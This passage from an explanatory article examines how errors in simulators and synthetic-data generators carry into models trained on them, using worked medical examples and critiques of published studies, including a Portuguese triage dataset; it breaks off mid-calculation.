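A small mismatch between the training simulations and the test data can cause large errors. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, trained a standard network on 100,000 simulated epidemics to estimate the infection and recovery rates from six summary figures, such as the highest number of infections and the day it occurred. In the misspecified test, 5% of each weekend's cases were counted on Monday instead, as might happen if offices reported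 late.

| Measure | Simulator correct | Weekend cases reported late |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (1 = the spread of values used in training) | 0.047 | 0.67 |
| Average share of ranges containing the true values (ideal: 50%) | 52% | 5% |
| Average log density at the true values (higher is better) | 3.19 | −6.03 |

The middle row follows from the paper's coverage score. For each epidemic, the network gives ranges that should contain the true values with stated probabilities from 0% to 100%. Averaged over these probabilities, a calibrated network's ranges contain the true values half the time. With late reporting, the ranges almost always missed them. The network's estimates also showed very little uncertainty, with an average spread only 7% of the spread in training.

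One of the six summary figures measures how closely each day's count resembles the previous day's. Simulated epidemics rise and fall smoothly, so a weekly dip probably makes this figure unlike anything in the training data. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and Warne, 2026) attributes unreliable estimates to this sort of extrapolation beyond the training data. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for simulation-based inference, a network may no longer estimate the quantity it was trained for when the observed data differ severely from the simulations.

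An error can also be invisible in the inputs. O'Callaghan and colleagues trained networks on a pendulum that swings forever and tested them on one whose swings gradually die away. The real inputs looked much like simulated inputs with a lower amplitude. The standard network's ranges contained the true values only about 3% of the time on average. The team's correction method, which uses unlabelled real observations, did no better on this measure because the error wasn't detectable in those observations.

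A medical generator could fail in the same way if it left out a drug that slows the pulse. A treated patient with a serious infection would then look like an untreated patient with a mild one, and both sets of vital signs would be common in the training data.

Testing the model on more generated records will not reveal such failures. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, point out that a low validation loss confirms good performance only on the simulator's own data. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, trained networks to locate the centre of a cloud of points and tested them on clouds much more scattered than the simulated ones. One type of network failed badly on these clouds but still did well on simulated data.

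It is also hard to predict how a network will fail. Older statistical methods have a known limit under misspecification. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes it as a wrong but interpretable estimate, the parameter setting that brings the simulator closest to reality in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The 2025 review by Kelly and colleagues found no equivalent theory for neural networks. In the review's worked example, where the sensible estimate was zero, a network trained to produce the posterior directly gave that estimate, but one trained to produce the likelihood gave an answer at the edge of the permitted range.

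### A simulator that was right about some things

The derivation also predicts that the model will succeed wherever the generator's answers are close to the real ones. Manduchi, Wehenkel and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Leveraging Cardiovascular Simulations for In-Vivo Prediction of Cardiac Biomarkers*. They simulated blood flow in about 80,000 virtual people and trained a network only on these simulations to estimate several measures of heart function from a few seconds of arterial blood pressure. They then tested it on 10,348 recordings from 49 surgical patients.

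The network estimated heart rate accurately. Its error for cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute, was similar to that of existing monitoring devices, whose error often exceeds the clinically acceptable limit of 30%. For most patients, the correlation between its estimates and the measured values over time was above 0.7. Its estimates of vascular resistance (how strongly the blood vessels oppose blood flow) were more biased.

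The team suspects that the simulator is wrong about resistance, although the device that supplied the reference values may also be inaccurate. Heart rate is an easier test because a model can estimate it from the spacing of the pulses, even if the simulator gets their shape wrong. The same generator can therefore be good enough for one output and misleading for another, so developers have to check each output separately.

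### When only the mix of inputs is wrong

The extra loss depends on the generator's outcome probability for each set of inputs, so a generator can produce the inputs in the wrong proportions without adding to this loss. Suppose the fever generator gives 60% of patients a fever when the real figure is 30%, but has the correct probability of urgency for each combination of findings. A flexible model trained on unlimited records learns the same four probabilities at either fever rate, but with limited records it learns less about the combinations that the generator produces too rarely.

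This exemption doesn't cover the many medical generators that draw the disease first. If such a generator makes pneumonia too common, it also makes pneumonia too likely for a patient with a given set of symptoms.

*A synthetic dataset of liver disorder patients* (Nicora, Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2023) contains both kinds of change. The team sampled 10,000 patients from a published Bayesian network, then changed some of its settings and sampled 500 more. In the second group, the probability of being female fell from 60% to 40%, the age distribution changed, and the probability of hospitalisation rose from 35% to 65%.

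The team's models had to predict hospitalisation. In a network where sex, age and hospitalisation have no parents, changing the mix of sexes and ages does not change the correct prediction for any patient whose sex and age the model is given. Raising the rate of hospitalisation multiplies every patient's odds of it by about 3.4, so a correct prediction of 30% becomes about 60%. The models performed differently on the two groups, but the team made all the changes at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

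O'Callaghan and colleagues tested what happens when only the mix of answers in the training data is wrong. They used a simulator to train a network to infer a star's temperature, surface gravity and metal content from its light. They trained it on a typical mix of Milky Way stars, then tested it on stars with very little metal, keeping the physics the same. The network's ranges should have contained the true values 50% of the time, but on average they did so only 21% of the time, partly because the training set had few stars like these.

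In medicine, simulated and real patients can differ widely. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2025) used simulated patients whose cardiac output ranged from 2 to 20 litres per minute, with an average of about 9. The 350 real patients averaged 5.1. When a recording is ambiguous, the estimate from a network trained on the simulations will be pulled towards the higher average. The paper's method, which also used 200 labelled real recordings, performed much better than training on simulations alone. The simulated and real pressure waves also differed, so the mismatch in cardiac output may not explain all of the improvement.

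### When a limited model averages errors out

The critics' derivation assumes a model flexible enough to reproduce every detail of the generator. A simpler model can fail to reproduce some of the generator's mistakes.

Suppose an expert supplies the probability of hospital admission for ten equally common age bands. The real probability is 20% in every band, but the expert guesses 10% for five of them and 30% for the other five. A flexible model learns all ten wrong figures, which adds 0.035 to its average loss. A model that ignores age predicts the correct 20% for everyone.

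This works only if the errors point in different directions. If the expert guesses 30% for every band, both models predict 30%. A simple model also loses real differences along with false ones, so if the true risk is 10% in half the bands and 30% in the others, only the flexible model is accurate. The developer cannot use generated records to tell whether the differences are real, because the records look the same either way.

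Neural networks do not always follow the generator's posterior exactly. In the experiment with scattered clouds of points, Elsemüller and colleagues also calculated the exact posterior for the assumed generator. The networks were less sensitive than the exact calculation to a wrong assumption about scatter, but more sensitive to a wrong assumption about where the centres of the clouds usually lie. A developer therefore cannot count on a network to reduce the effect of the generator's wrong assumptions.

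### When a wrong probability leaves the decision unchanged

Log loss penalises every error in a probability, but a user who only acts or waits is affected only if the error moves the probability across the decision threshold. In the fever example, missing an urgent patient was five times as harmful as a false alarm, which put the threshold at 1/6, or about 17%. The table adds invented values for the real probabilities to that example and keeps the mix of findings the same.

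| Findings | Patients per 1,000 | Urgent in the generator | Urgent in reality | Divergence | Model's advice | Best advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | 90% | 70% | 0.154 | act | act |
| Fever only | 270 | 30% | 10% | 0.116 | act | wait |
| Low blood pressure only | 70 | 40% | 60% | 0.081 | act | act |
| Neither | 630 | 2% | 5% | 0.016 | wait | wait |

The generator is wrong in every row, and the average extra loss is 0.052 per patient, but only patients with a fever alone receive the wrong advice. Acting on all 270 causes 243 false alarms. Waiting would miss 27 urgent patients, which counts as 135 false alarms, so the generator's error adds the equivalent of 108 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The divergence is largest for patients with both findings, but the error does not change the advice they receive.

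A change of advice does little harm when the real probability is close to the threshold. With these harms, the wrong advice adds an expected loss per patient, measured in false alarms, of six times the distance between the real probability and 1/6. If the generator gives 18% and the real probability is 15%, the model wrongly advises action, which adds a loss equivalent to only 0.1 false alarms per patient.

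In general, a small divergence guarantees little harm, though a large one may or may not matter. For a yes-or-no outcome, the divergence is at least 2(r − p)², where *r* and *p* are the real and generated probabilities. A divergence of 0.0002 therefore means that the two probabilities differ by at most one percentage point, and the loss from a wrong decision is then at most 0.06 false alarms.

A hospital that ranks its patients needs even less accuracy from the generator, because only the order of the risks has to be right. Suppose the department has 100 urgent places for every 1,000 patients and gives them to those at highest risk. The generator's probabilities for the four groups are all wrong, but they rank the groups correctly. The places therefore still go to the patients at highest risk, who are the 30 with both findings and the 70 with low blood pressure alone.

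These exemptions hold only while the user's policy stays the same. If the department decides that a missed urgent case is 30 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/31, or about 3%. Acting on a fever alone is then correct. The harmful error is now in the probability for patients with neither finding, because the generator's 2% is below the new threshold and the real 5% is above it. For these patients, 630 in every 1,000, the model recommends waiting when they should be seen urgently.

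## Does sampled data prevent overfitting?

Training on enough sampled records prevents overfitting in the sense of learning accidents of the training records. In a looser sense, "overfitting" also means failing on real patients who differ from those records, and sampling may not reduce that failure. Supporters of sampling often say that random draws keep a model from overfitting. A paper on a synthetic dataset for Portuguese emergency triage, for example, makes this claim without a full performance test.

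### Memorising the sample and mistaking the generator for reality

Suppose again that all four left-handed patients in a small dataset happen to have pneumonia, and that the generator assigns pneumonia to left-handed and right-handed patients at the same 2% rate. If a developer draws enough records to include 10,000 left-handed patients, the share of them with pneumonia will almost certainly lie between 1.7% and 2.3%, so the accidental link between left-handedness and pneumonia disappears. If the developer also uses each record only once, every record serves as a test before the model learns from it, and memorising records does not improve the model's results.

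This protection comes from the number of records, not from the randomness. A developer who draws 200 records and trains on them for hundreds of passes can overfit as badly as with 200 real ones. Sampling the labels at random makes overfitting easier because, as in the fever example, the share of urgent cases in a small group can differ widely from the generator's probability by chance, and a model can learn that chance difference. A fixed rule avoids this problem because it gives every record in the group the same label.

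Sampling more records does not remove the mismatch between the generator and real data. The Captcha network that Le and colleagues trained had hardly overfitted in the first sense, yet it failed on real images. An and Cockrell use "overfitting" in the second sense, so supporters and critics are sometimes arguing about different failures.

### Twenty patients and 100,000 records

A fitted generator also carries the sampling error of the real data behind it. Suppose 3 of 20 real patients have a complication after an operation. The estimated rate is 15%, and its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is

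√(0.15 × 0.85 / 20) = 0.080, or 8 percentage points

An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%.

A developer sets the complication rate in a generator to 15% and draws 100,000 records. An analyst who treats these records as real patients will calculate a standard error of 0.11 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 14.8% to 15.2%. This interval estimates only the rate the developer chose, so the records add no information about the true rate.

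If *n* is the number of real patients, *m* the number of synthetic ones and *p* the true rate, the variance of the estimate is roughly

p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)/m

If *p* is 15%, the standard error with 20 real and 20 synthetic patients is 11.3 percentage points. With 100,000 synthetic patients, it falls to 8.0 points. Only more real patients could reduce it much further, because almost all the remaining error comes from the small real sample.

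The difference can change a treatment decision. If the true complication rate is 8%, about one in five groups of 20 patients will still have three or more complications, a rate of at least 15%. Suppose surgeons give a preventive drug when the risk is above 10%. A model trained on the 100,000 records recommends the drug for the average patient, who does not need it, and the size of the training set makes the advice look well founded.

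Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, warn about this error in clinical trials. Some researchers propose adding generated patients to trials that recruited too few real ones. When standard statistical methods are applied to the mixture, confidence intervals can miss the true effect more often than they should, and tests find too many false effects. Supporters have checked the idea by replicating trials with known results, but a trial that is really short of patients has no known result to check against. Some methods can correct the error. One, prediction-powered inference, uses real outcomes to measure and remove the bias in predicted ones, and it works for averages, quantiles and some regressions. Most of these methods fill in missing values for real patients instead of adding invented patients.

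Sampled data can make patterns look falsely certain, just as it can with rates. If a flexible generator learns from the dataset with four left-handed patients, it may give pneumonia to every left-handed patient it produces. The model then trains on thousands of distinct records of left-handed patients with pneumonia. Fresh batches repeat the coincidence because the overfitting is now in the generator rather than the model.

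### How a wrong generator can still help

Sampled data can reduce overfitting when the generator is simpler than reality, because the simplification can act as *regularisation*, which means anything that stops a model from following its training data too closely. The random extra findings that Ravuri and colleagues added to their training cases are one form of it. Another is a fitted Bayesian network with no arrow between handedness and pneumonia, which gives left-handed patients the same rate of pneumonia as everyone else. This removes a chance association in the original records, but it would remove a real one too. The developer accepts some bias (a consistent error) in return for less variance (error that changes from sample to sample).

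The complication rate shows when this is a good bargain. Suppose the true rate is 8%, and a hand-built generator has a rate of 12%, taken from studies of other hospitals. The developer gives weight *w* to the synthetic records and 1 − *w* to the real ones. The average squared error of the combined estimate is

(1 − w)² × 0.08 × 0.92/n + w² × (0.12 − 0.08)²

where the first term is variance and the second is squared bias. The table gives the square root of the total, in percentage points.

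| Weight on synthetic records | Typical error with 20 real patients | Typical error with 2,000 real patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If a generator's rate is 50% above the true rate and the generator gets 70% of the weight, it still cuts the error nearly in half with 20 patients, but it makes the error more than four times as large with 2,000.

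The generator helps here because its 12% rate comes from other patients. If the developer had fitted it to the same 20 patients, it would have reproduced their 15% rate, and mixing its records with the observed ones would give 15% at every weight.

In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) analyse a general version of this trade-off, treating an endless supply of synthetic records as a pull towards the generator's predictions. They derive an upper limit on the model's error that follows a U-shaped curve, first falling and then rising as the pull grows. Their experiments on photographs and brain scans also show this U-shape. The best amount of synthetic data depends on the mismatch between the generator and the real data. More synthetic data is better if there is no mismatch, but otherwise the best amount grows more slowly than the number of real records. In the paper's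 illustrative setting, it grows only about 5.7-fold when the number of real records grows tenfold. A developer who does not know the size of the mismatch cannot calculate the best amount in advance.

### Where the extra information comes from

Kulynych and colleagues analyse augmentation in general terms. A developer has a base dataset and adds synthetic records derived from an augmentation source, which may be the base dataset itself, another hospital's data, expert knowledge or a pretrained model. The augmentation succeeds if

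L(model trained on both) < L(model trained on the base data)

where L is the expected error among the patients on whom the hospital will use the model.

When the generator is fitted to the base dataset, the synthetic records may smooth the model's predictions, but they add no information about those patients. If the base data include no older women, the generator can't learn about them. Kulynych and colleagues cite studies in which this kind of augmentation did about as well as much simpler methods, or modestly better. One simple method copies existing records at random. Another, SMOTE (2002), creates a record by choosing a point between two similar real ones.

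Sampled data can help more when the generator also learns from an outside source. In one of the paper's cases, researchers trained an image generator on a wide collection that included unlabelled images from the place where they meant to use the diagnostic model. Diagnostic models trained on a mix of real and synthetic images performed more evenly across patient groups and better at new sites.

Recent experiments with tabular data fit this account. *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* (2026) presents a generator first trained on a large collection of other tables. Adding its records to real data improved models, while adding records from generators trained from scratch made them worse. *Active Tabular Augmentation via Policy-Guided Diffusion Inpainting* (2026) describes adding 500 synthetic records to real training sets, some with only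 20 records. With several generators, the model did worse than with real data alone in a fair share of cases.

### Augmentation on 13 health datasets

The largest test of augmentation on health tables is more favourable. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples*, Liu, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) used 13 large datasets, including hospital discharges, insurance claims and a birth registry. They set aside 30% of each for testing and drew training sets from the rest, in 40 sizes from 20 to 50,000 records. They fitted four generators to each training set: a chain of decision trees, a Bayesian network, a generative adversarial network and a variational autoencoder (a neural network that compresses records and rebuilds them with variation). They then added different amounts of synthetic data, trained a model made of many small decision trees, and measured its AUC on the real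 test records. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Augmentation helped most when there were few real records, sometimes by more than 0.1. The benefit faded at about 650 records in a simple dataset of insurance claims and at about 3,000 in a complex one of drug side effects. With larger training sets, augmentation sometimes made performance worse. None of the four generators was best in every case.

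The team turned these results into a formula that predicts whether augmentation will help. The predicted chance of improvement is higher for small datasets, balanced outcomes, variables with many categories and, above all, a low starting AUC. For 500 records, a 20% outcome rate and 20 predictor parameters, the published coefficients give a 77% chance of improvement if the starting AUC is 0.70, but 42% if it is 0.90. The formula was right 76% of the time on datasets that were not used to fit it.

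The team then tried seven small datasets for which the formula recommended augmentation. The last column gives the result of adding copies of real records instead of synthetic ones.

| Dataset | Real records | AUC, real only | AUC, synthetic added | AUC, copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot flashes | 360 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Colorectal cancer, Denmark | 700 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Breast cancer, Portugal | 116 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
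| Breast cancer, Yugoslavia | 277 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Colposcopy (examination of the cervix) | 92 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 600 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Thoracic surgery | 470 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The relative gains of 4.3% to 43% are probably too high. For each dataset, Liu and colleagues tried amounts from 7 to about a million synthetic records with each of four generators, and reported the combination with the best AUC on the test records. Choosing the best of many noisy scores produces an apparent gain even when none of the options improves the model. If 100 useless options each had an independent error of 0.03 in AUC, the best would look about 0.075 better than it was. The inflation here is likely to be smaller, because every option was scored on the same test patients and the errors were therefore not independent. The team tested the copies only at the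 amount chosen for the generator, so the copies did not benefit from this selection, but for thoracic surgery they still did better than the synthetic records.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to greater diversity, meaning more records unlike the originals. The synthetic records were more diverse than the copies on average. But for the Danish and thoracic datasets, the synthetic records' diversity score was 0.0000, lower than the copies' score, and the AUC still rose. Smoothing may explain those two gains better than diversity does.

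### Training on synthetic records alone

When synthetic records replace the real ones, no real data remain in the training set to offset the generator's errors. In *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, Shrivastava (2026) gave seven generators, three of them neural networks, between 200 and 20,000 real rows from eight public datasets. He trained three standard models on the synthetic rows and averaged their AUC on real test rows. He also ran four small clinical datasets at their full size. He had published his hypothesis and methods before running the main tests. In 23 of the 24 pairings of a neural network with one of the eight datasets, the network never beat the best simple method by more than the variation between repeated runs.

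The simple method was usually SMOTE or a variant of it. With 200 rows, models trained on data from the best simple method came within 0.017 of the AUC of models trained on real rows. On two datasets they did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.763 against 0.745 for stroke and 0.711 against 0.709 for credit default. Shrivastava attributes this to interpolation between the few real patients who had the outcome, which would be a form of regularisation, but both differences are well within the variation between runs.

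Records from a neural generator trained on more data can be nearly as useful for training as real records. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) presents a model that generates whole health-record histories. When tested on real patients, prediction models trained only on its output did about as well as models trained on real data at predicting hospitalisation and at predicting stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. They did slightly worse on two other tasks. Adding the synthetic records to the real ones modestly improved performance on all four tasks.

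Earlier studies are now mainly of historical interest. *Reliability of Supervised Machine Learning Using Synthetic Data in Health Care* (Rankin, 2020) used 19 public health datasets, three generators and five types of model. In 263 of 285 comparisons, the model trained on synthetic records was less accurate on real records than the model trained on real ones. The average difference was 6 or 7 percentage points for three model types, but 18 for random forests and 19 for single decision trees.

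The figures for trees look unreliable. Decision trees trained on real data scored exactly 100% on seven datasets. On one of these, which has 106 patients in six classes, a support vector machine reached only 66%. The paper describes separate training and test records, but these scores suggest that the trees were tested on records they had been trained on. If so, the trees trained on real data had overfitted in the first sense, and much of the gap exists because they memorized those records, not because the generators were faulty.

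In 2021, Wang, Myles and colleagues reported in *Evaluating a Longitudinal Synthetic Data Generator using Real World Data* that models trained on synthetic records predicted almost as well as models trained on real ones. The records came from a British app on which women with diabetes in pregnancy record their blood glucose, and the models predicted who would need medication. The test set was a later group of 7,733 women from more hospitals. The average AUC was 0.773 for models trained on real records, and 0.770 and 0.772 for those trained on two synthetic versions.

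These synthetic records were very similar to the real ones. For each glucose series, the team sampled repeatedly from a Bayesian network and kept the values nearest to a real patient's. In the faster version, called HERMES, every other value was a slightly shifted real reading. The result is therefore weak evidence about generators whose records differ more from the real data. Even with records this similar, the HERMES models classified fewer women correctly at a threshold of 50% than the models trained on real data did (79% compared with 82%), though they ranked the women equally well.

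Folguera-Profitós (2026) reviewed 160 studies of medical images and found that training on synthetic images alone generally did worse than training on real ones. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised the AUC by a median of 4.0%, but only 38% of the studies had a low risk of bias. Images differ from tabular records because a slightly altered scan usually still shows the same disease, whereas a small change to one value in a table can change the correct diagnosis.

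### What a held-out synthetic set can detect

Many developers test a model on synthetic records held out of training. This is a sound test for memorisation. A model that scores 99% on its training records and 70% on new ones from the same generator has overfitted to the sample. As with the scientific simulators, the test cannot detect a mismatch between the generator and the real distribution, because it uses only generated records. The model would get the same score whether it was meant for one hospital or for another with the opposite pattern of disease.

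Al-Ars, Agba and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *NLICE*. They generated patients from SymCat, a public database that gives the probability of each symptom in 801 conditions. They then worked with medical specialists to build a richer generator, which covers 55 conditions and describes a symptom by its nature, location, intensity, timing and triggers, so that a dry cough differs from a cough with mucus. A naive Bayes model, which assumes that findings are independent among patients with the same condition, ranked the correct condition first in 58.8% of the SymCat cases and 82.0% of the cases from the richer generator.

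Neither figure estimates accuracy on real patients, because the team tested the models only on synthetic records. The generator assumes the same kind of independence as naive Bayes, and the team acknowledges that real patients are more complicated. Part of the improvement may come from using 55 candidate conditions instead of 801.

Al-Ars and colleagues tested what happens when the generator changes. They gave each condition up to five extra symptoms that often accompany its existing ones, to simulate symptoms missing from the database. When these symptoms were as common as the condition's most common existing one, the accuracy of naive Bayes fell from 58.8% to 9.9% on the SymCat cases, but only from 82.0% to 76.9% on the richer cases. Testing on held-out records from the original generator would not have revealed either drop. The altered records also don't show which symptoms the database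 really lacks.

Other researchers label such scores more carefully. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) includes results on Synthea's artificial patients but calls those results an "upper-bound sanity check" rather than evidence about the real world.

A synthetic test can also underestimate how well a model performs on real patients. When Wang and colleagues tested each model on held-out records from its own dataset, the HERMES models did significantly worse than the others, but they matched the others' AUC on the 7,733 real patients.

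### What matching averages and correlations can detect

Developers also compare the synthetic records with real ones, usually one or two variables at a time. These comparisons can expose a faulty generator, but a good match is only weak evidence that the generator is sound. In one of Shrivastava's generators, every variable has the right distribution but is independent of the others. On a census dataset with 10,000 training rows, models trained on its output had an AUC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. A Gaussian copula, which adds the pairwise correlations, raised the AUC to 0.79, compared with 0.91 for models trained on the real rows.

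Sampled data can match the real data perfectly on every pair of variables and still contain a serious error. In an invented example, patients with a certain disease need exactly one of two blood thinners, because taking neither risks a clot and taking both risks a bleed. Half the patients take drug A and half take drug B, independently of each other.

| Drugs taken | Patients per 1,000 | Real risk of admission | Risk in the generator |
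|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 250 | 18% | 10% |
| A only | 250 | 2% | 10% |
| B only | 250 | 2% | 10% |
| Both | 250 | 18% | 10% |

The risk is 10% in both columns, both overall and among patients who take A, and it is the same among those who do not. The same is true for B. Every average and pairwise correlation matches exactly, but a model trained on the sampled records cannot identify the 500 patients who account for 90 of the 100 admissions.

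The mismatch between real and synthetic data tends to grow with the number of variables compared. In *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software*, Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2020) fitted a Bayesian network to the records of British family doctors. Every categorical variable passed when tested individually. The team then took samples of 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic patients and compared the joint distributions of small sets of the 23 variables. About 75% of pairs, 67% of triples and 59% of sets of four passed, whereas about 95% should pass if the two distributions were identical. Tucker and colleagues say that synthetic samples do not differ from real ones significantly more than two real samples differ from each other, but their table covers only the comparisons with synthetic records. They also found similar performance curves for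 models predicting stroke from real and synthetic data, though it is unclear whether they used real patients to test any model trained on synthetic records.

Expert inspection can miss errors in the set as a whole, because each record may still look plausible. When Wang and colleagues showed two doctors 20 synthetic records mixed with 10 real ones, one doctor recognised only 6 of the synthetic records and the other only 7. A doctor could not tell from a single patient with pneumonia that the generator gives the disease to 10% of patients instead of 2%.

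Kulynych and colleagues conclude that comparing synthetic data with real data validates the synthetic data only for the analyses included in the comparison. In the blood thinner example, a logistic regression that gives each drug a separate effect would predict 10% for everyone, whether it was trained on real or generated patients. The pairwise check is therefore enough to show that the synthetic data are as good as the real data for that model, although the model is useless with either. A decision tree would find the two high-risk groups in the real data but miss them in the synthetic data, so the same check is worthless for the tree.

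The data holder could run the user's exact analysis on both the real and synthetic data and compare the results, but could then simply give the user the real result. Some generators come with an accuracy guarantee for simple counts chosen in advance, as in the US Census Bureau's 2020 data. Guaranteeing accuracy for every possible analysis would undermine privacy, because an attacker with accurate answers to enough questions about a dataset can reconstruct the records of the people in it. Kulynych and colleagues say that findings are in "epistemic limbo" when they come from an analysis outside the tested set.

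Unlike the developer of a general-purpose dataset, the developer of a decision-support model knows what to test. But the test requires real patients from the place where the hospital will use the model, and they can be hard to find. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because a shortage of such patients is often why the developer turned to synthetic data. Testing may still be possible, since it takes far fewer patients than training. In the surgical example, the generator's complication rate is 15% and the true rate is 8%. Among 200 real patients, the model would predict 30 complications and about 16 would occur. The standard error of the observed rate is 1.9 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain a seven-point gap.

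## How wrong rates and labels in the generator change decisions

In the surgical example, the generator's complication rate was wrong because it came from only 20 patients. A larger source can also mislead if the data came from the wrong people, if the label measures something other than what its name suggests, or if the developer changed how common each outcome is. A Portuguese project on deciding which patients to treat first has all three problems, and its publications give enough detail to trace their effects on the advice.

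### Survey answers as training records

In *Synthetic Data Generation for Binary and Multi-Class Classification in the Health Domain*, Guerreiro, Leal and Pinho (2025) made training data for patient triage from an online survey that ran in Portugal from 2020 to 2023. About 40% of the respondents were university students, and the team recruited the others in public places.

The survey had 20 questions, each about two imaginary patients, A and B, who differ in one respect. In one question, A has a moderately painful disease and B a very painful one. In others, B has waited longer, is younger, or has children, or A is an alcoholic and B never drank. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (definitely treat A first) to 5 (definitely treat B first), where 3 means no preference.

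The team fitted a Gaussian copula to the survey data and used it to expand the dataset to about 100,000 records. They generated a different number of records for each priority class so that the classes would be equal in size.

A generator fitted to a survey reproduces the opinions of the people who answered it. Suppose 70% of students but only 40% of other adults would treat a 10-year-old before a 25-year-old. In a sample with 40% students, 52% of people would make this choice. If students make up 5% of the adult population, the true figure is about 42%, so the generator turns a minority view into a majority one. The gap in the real survey may be smaller, but its publications give no separate results for students.

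### What the "priority" label measures

Each row in this dataset gives the age, sex, education and marital status of a survey respondent, not a patient. The row is labelled "high-priority" if the average of the respondent's answers is 3 or more, and "low-priority" otherwise.

Patient B always has the stronger claim on the point being compared, such as more pain or a longer wait. A high average therefore means the respondent generally accepts these points as reasons to treat someone first. The label measures the respondent's attitude, and the 2,800 "high-priority cases" are respondents who mostly favoured patient B.

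Someone who answers "no preference" to every question has an average of exactly 3 and becomes a high-priority case. In the team's four-class version, averages from 1.50 to 3.49 count as "low priority", so the same person becomes a low-priority case.

*OPTIMA Health Priority* (Guerreiro, 2025), a master's dissertation, describes the decision-support system built on this data. A clinician scores a patient from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including pain, immediate risk of death, age, parenthood and value to the community, and the model assigns one of four priority levels. The model treats a 5 for pain the same way in both settings, although it meant "definitely treat the person in greater pain first" in the training data and means "extreme pain" on the clinician's screen.

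Averaging the answers also gives every question the same weight. The survey could not have supplied better weights, because the two patients in each question differed in only one respect. Respondents never had to choose, for example, between a patient about to die and a younger patient with more years to gain.

Pinho and Leal do report weights in a companion paper on a similar system, *An intelligent community-based system for healthcare prioritisation*. They give pain a weight of 17%, immediate risk of death 11% and social role 7%, and interpret these figures as the public's priorities. They calculated the weights from a statistic that compares the answers of people above and below the cut-off. If every respondent had definitely preferred the patient in greater pain, the two groups would not differ on that question and pain would have a weight of zero.

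### From the label to the advice

Vital Priority, the companion paper's system, uses no synthetic data, so it shows the effect of the label alone. Pinho and Leal trained it on answers from 1,984 people to 18 questions. They write that they averaged the scores for each patient across respondents, but this would have produced only 18 averages, far too few to train a model. They almost certainly averaged each respondent's answers instead, as in the dissertation.

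They tried the system on three invented patients. The third column below is the plain average of the nine scores they entered for each patient.

| Patient | Situation | Average score | System's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | middle-aged single parent in severe pain, not in immediate danger | 4.33 | priority |
| B | elderly person in immediate danger of death | 2.56 | non-priority |
| C | 15-year-old in moderate pain, not in immediate danger | 2.89 | non-priority |

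A clinician could reach the same three decisions by averaging each patient's scores and applying a cut-off of 3. Patient B has the maximum score for immediate danger, but low scores for age, dependants, social role and expected benefit pull the average down. If B were a doctor with three children and scored 5 instead of 1 for dependants and social role, the average would rise to 3.44 and the rule would make B a priority, with no change in B's medical condition.

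Pinho and Leal's survey cannot support their view that the advice on B is a reasonable balance of social values, because they never asked respondents how much imminent death should count against old age or a small expected benefit. In the larger survey, respondents leaned towards the patient who would die sooner, with an average answer of 3.93.

Similarly, in the dissertation's example, a patient scored 4 out of 5 for immediate risk of death averages 2.0 across the nine criteria, so OPTIMA assigns the second-lowest of its four levels. Training on 100,000 records instead of 3,000 only teaches the model this averaging rule more exactly.

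Pinho and Leal acknowledge that their sample was unrepresentative and left out health professionals, and say they meant to show feasibility. With a better sample, the survey would record public opinion more accurately, but the label would still describe respondents' opinions.

### Missing results and inconsistent counts

Guerreiro and colleagues claim in their abstract that models trained on the synthetic data perform about as well as models trained on real data. In the discussion, they say that the study did not include "a full evaluation of model performance metrics". The paper contains no results from any trained model, and they describe training one as the next step. It compares the real and synthetic records on averages, spreads and similar statistics.

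The dissertation reports the missing results. Its best model, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached 99% accuracy with two classes and 98% with four. These figures do not support the abstract's claim either, because Guerreiro trained and tested the model on mixtures of real and synthetic records and did not report a model trained on real records alone. High accuracy was to be expected, as with the rule-made labels in the fever example, because the model's inputs were the same 20 answers whose average determines the label.

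The number of respondents is also unclear. Guerreiro and colleagues put it at 2,125, but their priority classes add up to 3,075 and one of their tables gives 3,085. They say they couldn't classify some people because of missing answers, but that could only make the classified total smaller than the number of respondents, not larger. The dissertation gives 3,085 respondents, which fits 3,075 classified cases. The 2,125 figure is the size of the companion paper's survey and may have come from there by mistake.

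The final two-class dataset also has two versions, one with 52,800 records in each class and the other with 50,000. The average age of the respondents is 24 in the text and 36 in a table. These differences don't affect the next calculation, which uses only the original class sizes and the fact that the final classes are equal in size.

### What equal classes do to a probability

The survey produced 275 low-priority and 2,800 high-priority cases, so the base rate of low priority was 8.9%. In the final dataset it is 50%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an outcome for a given case are

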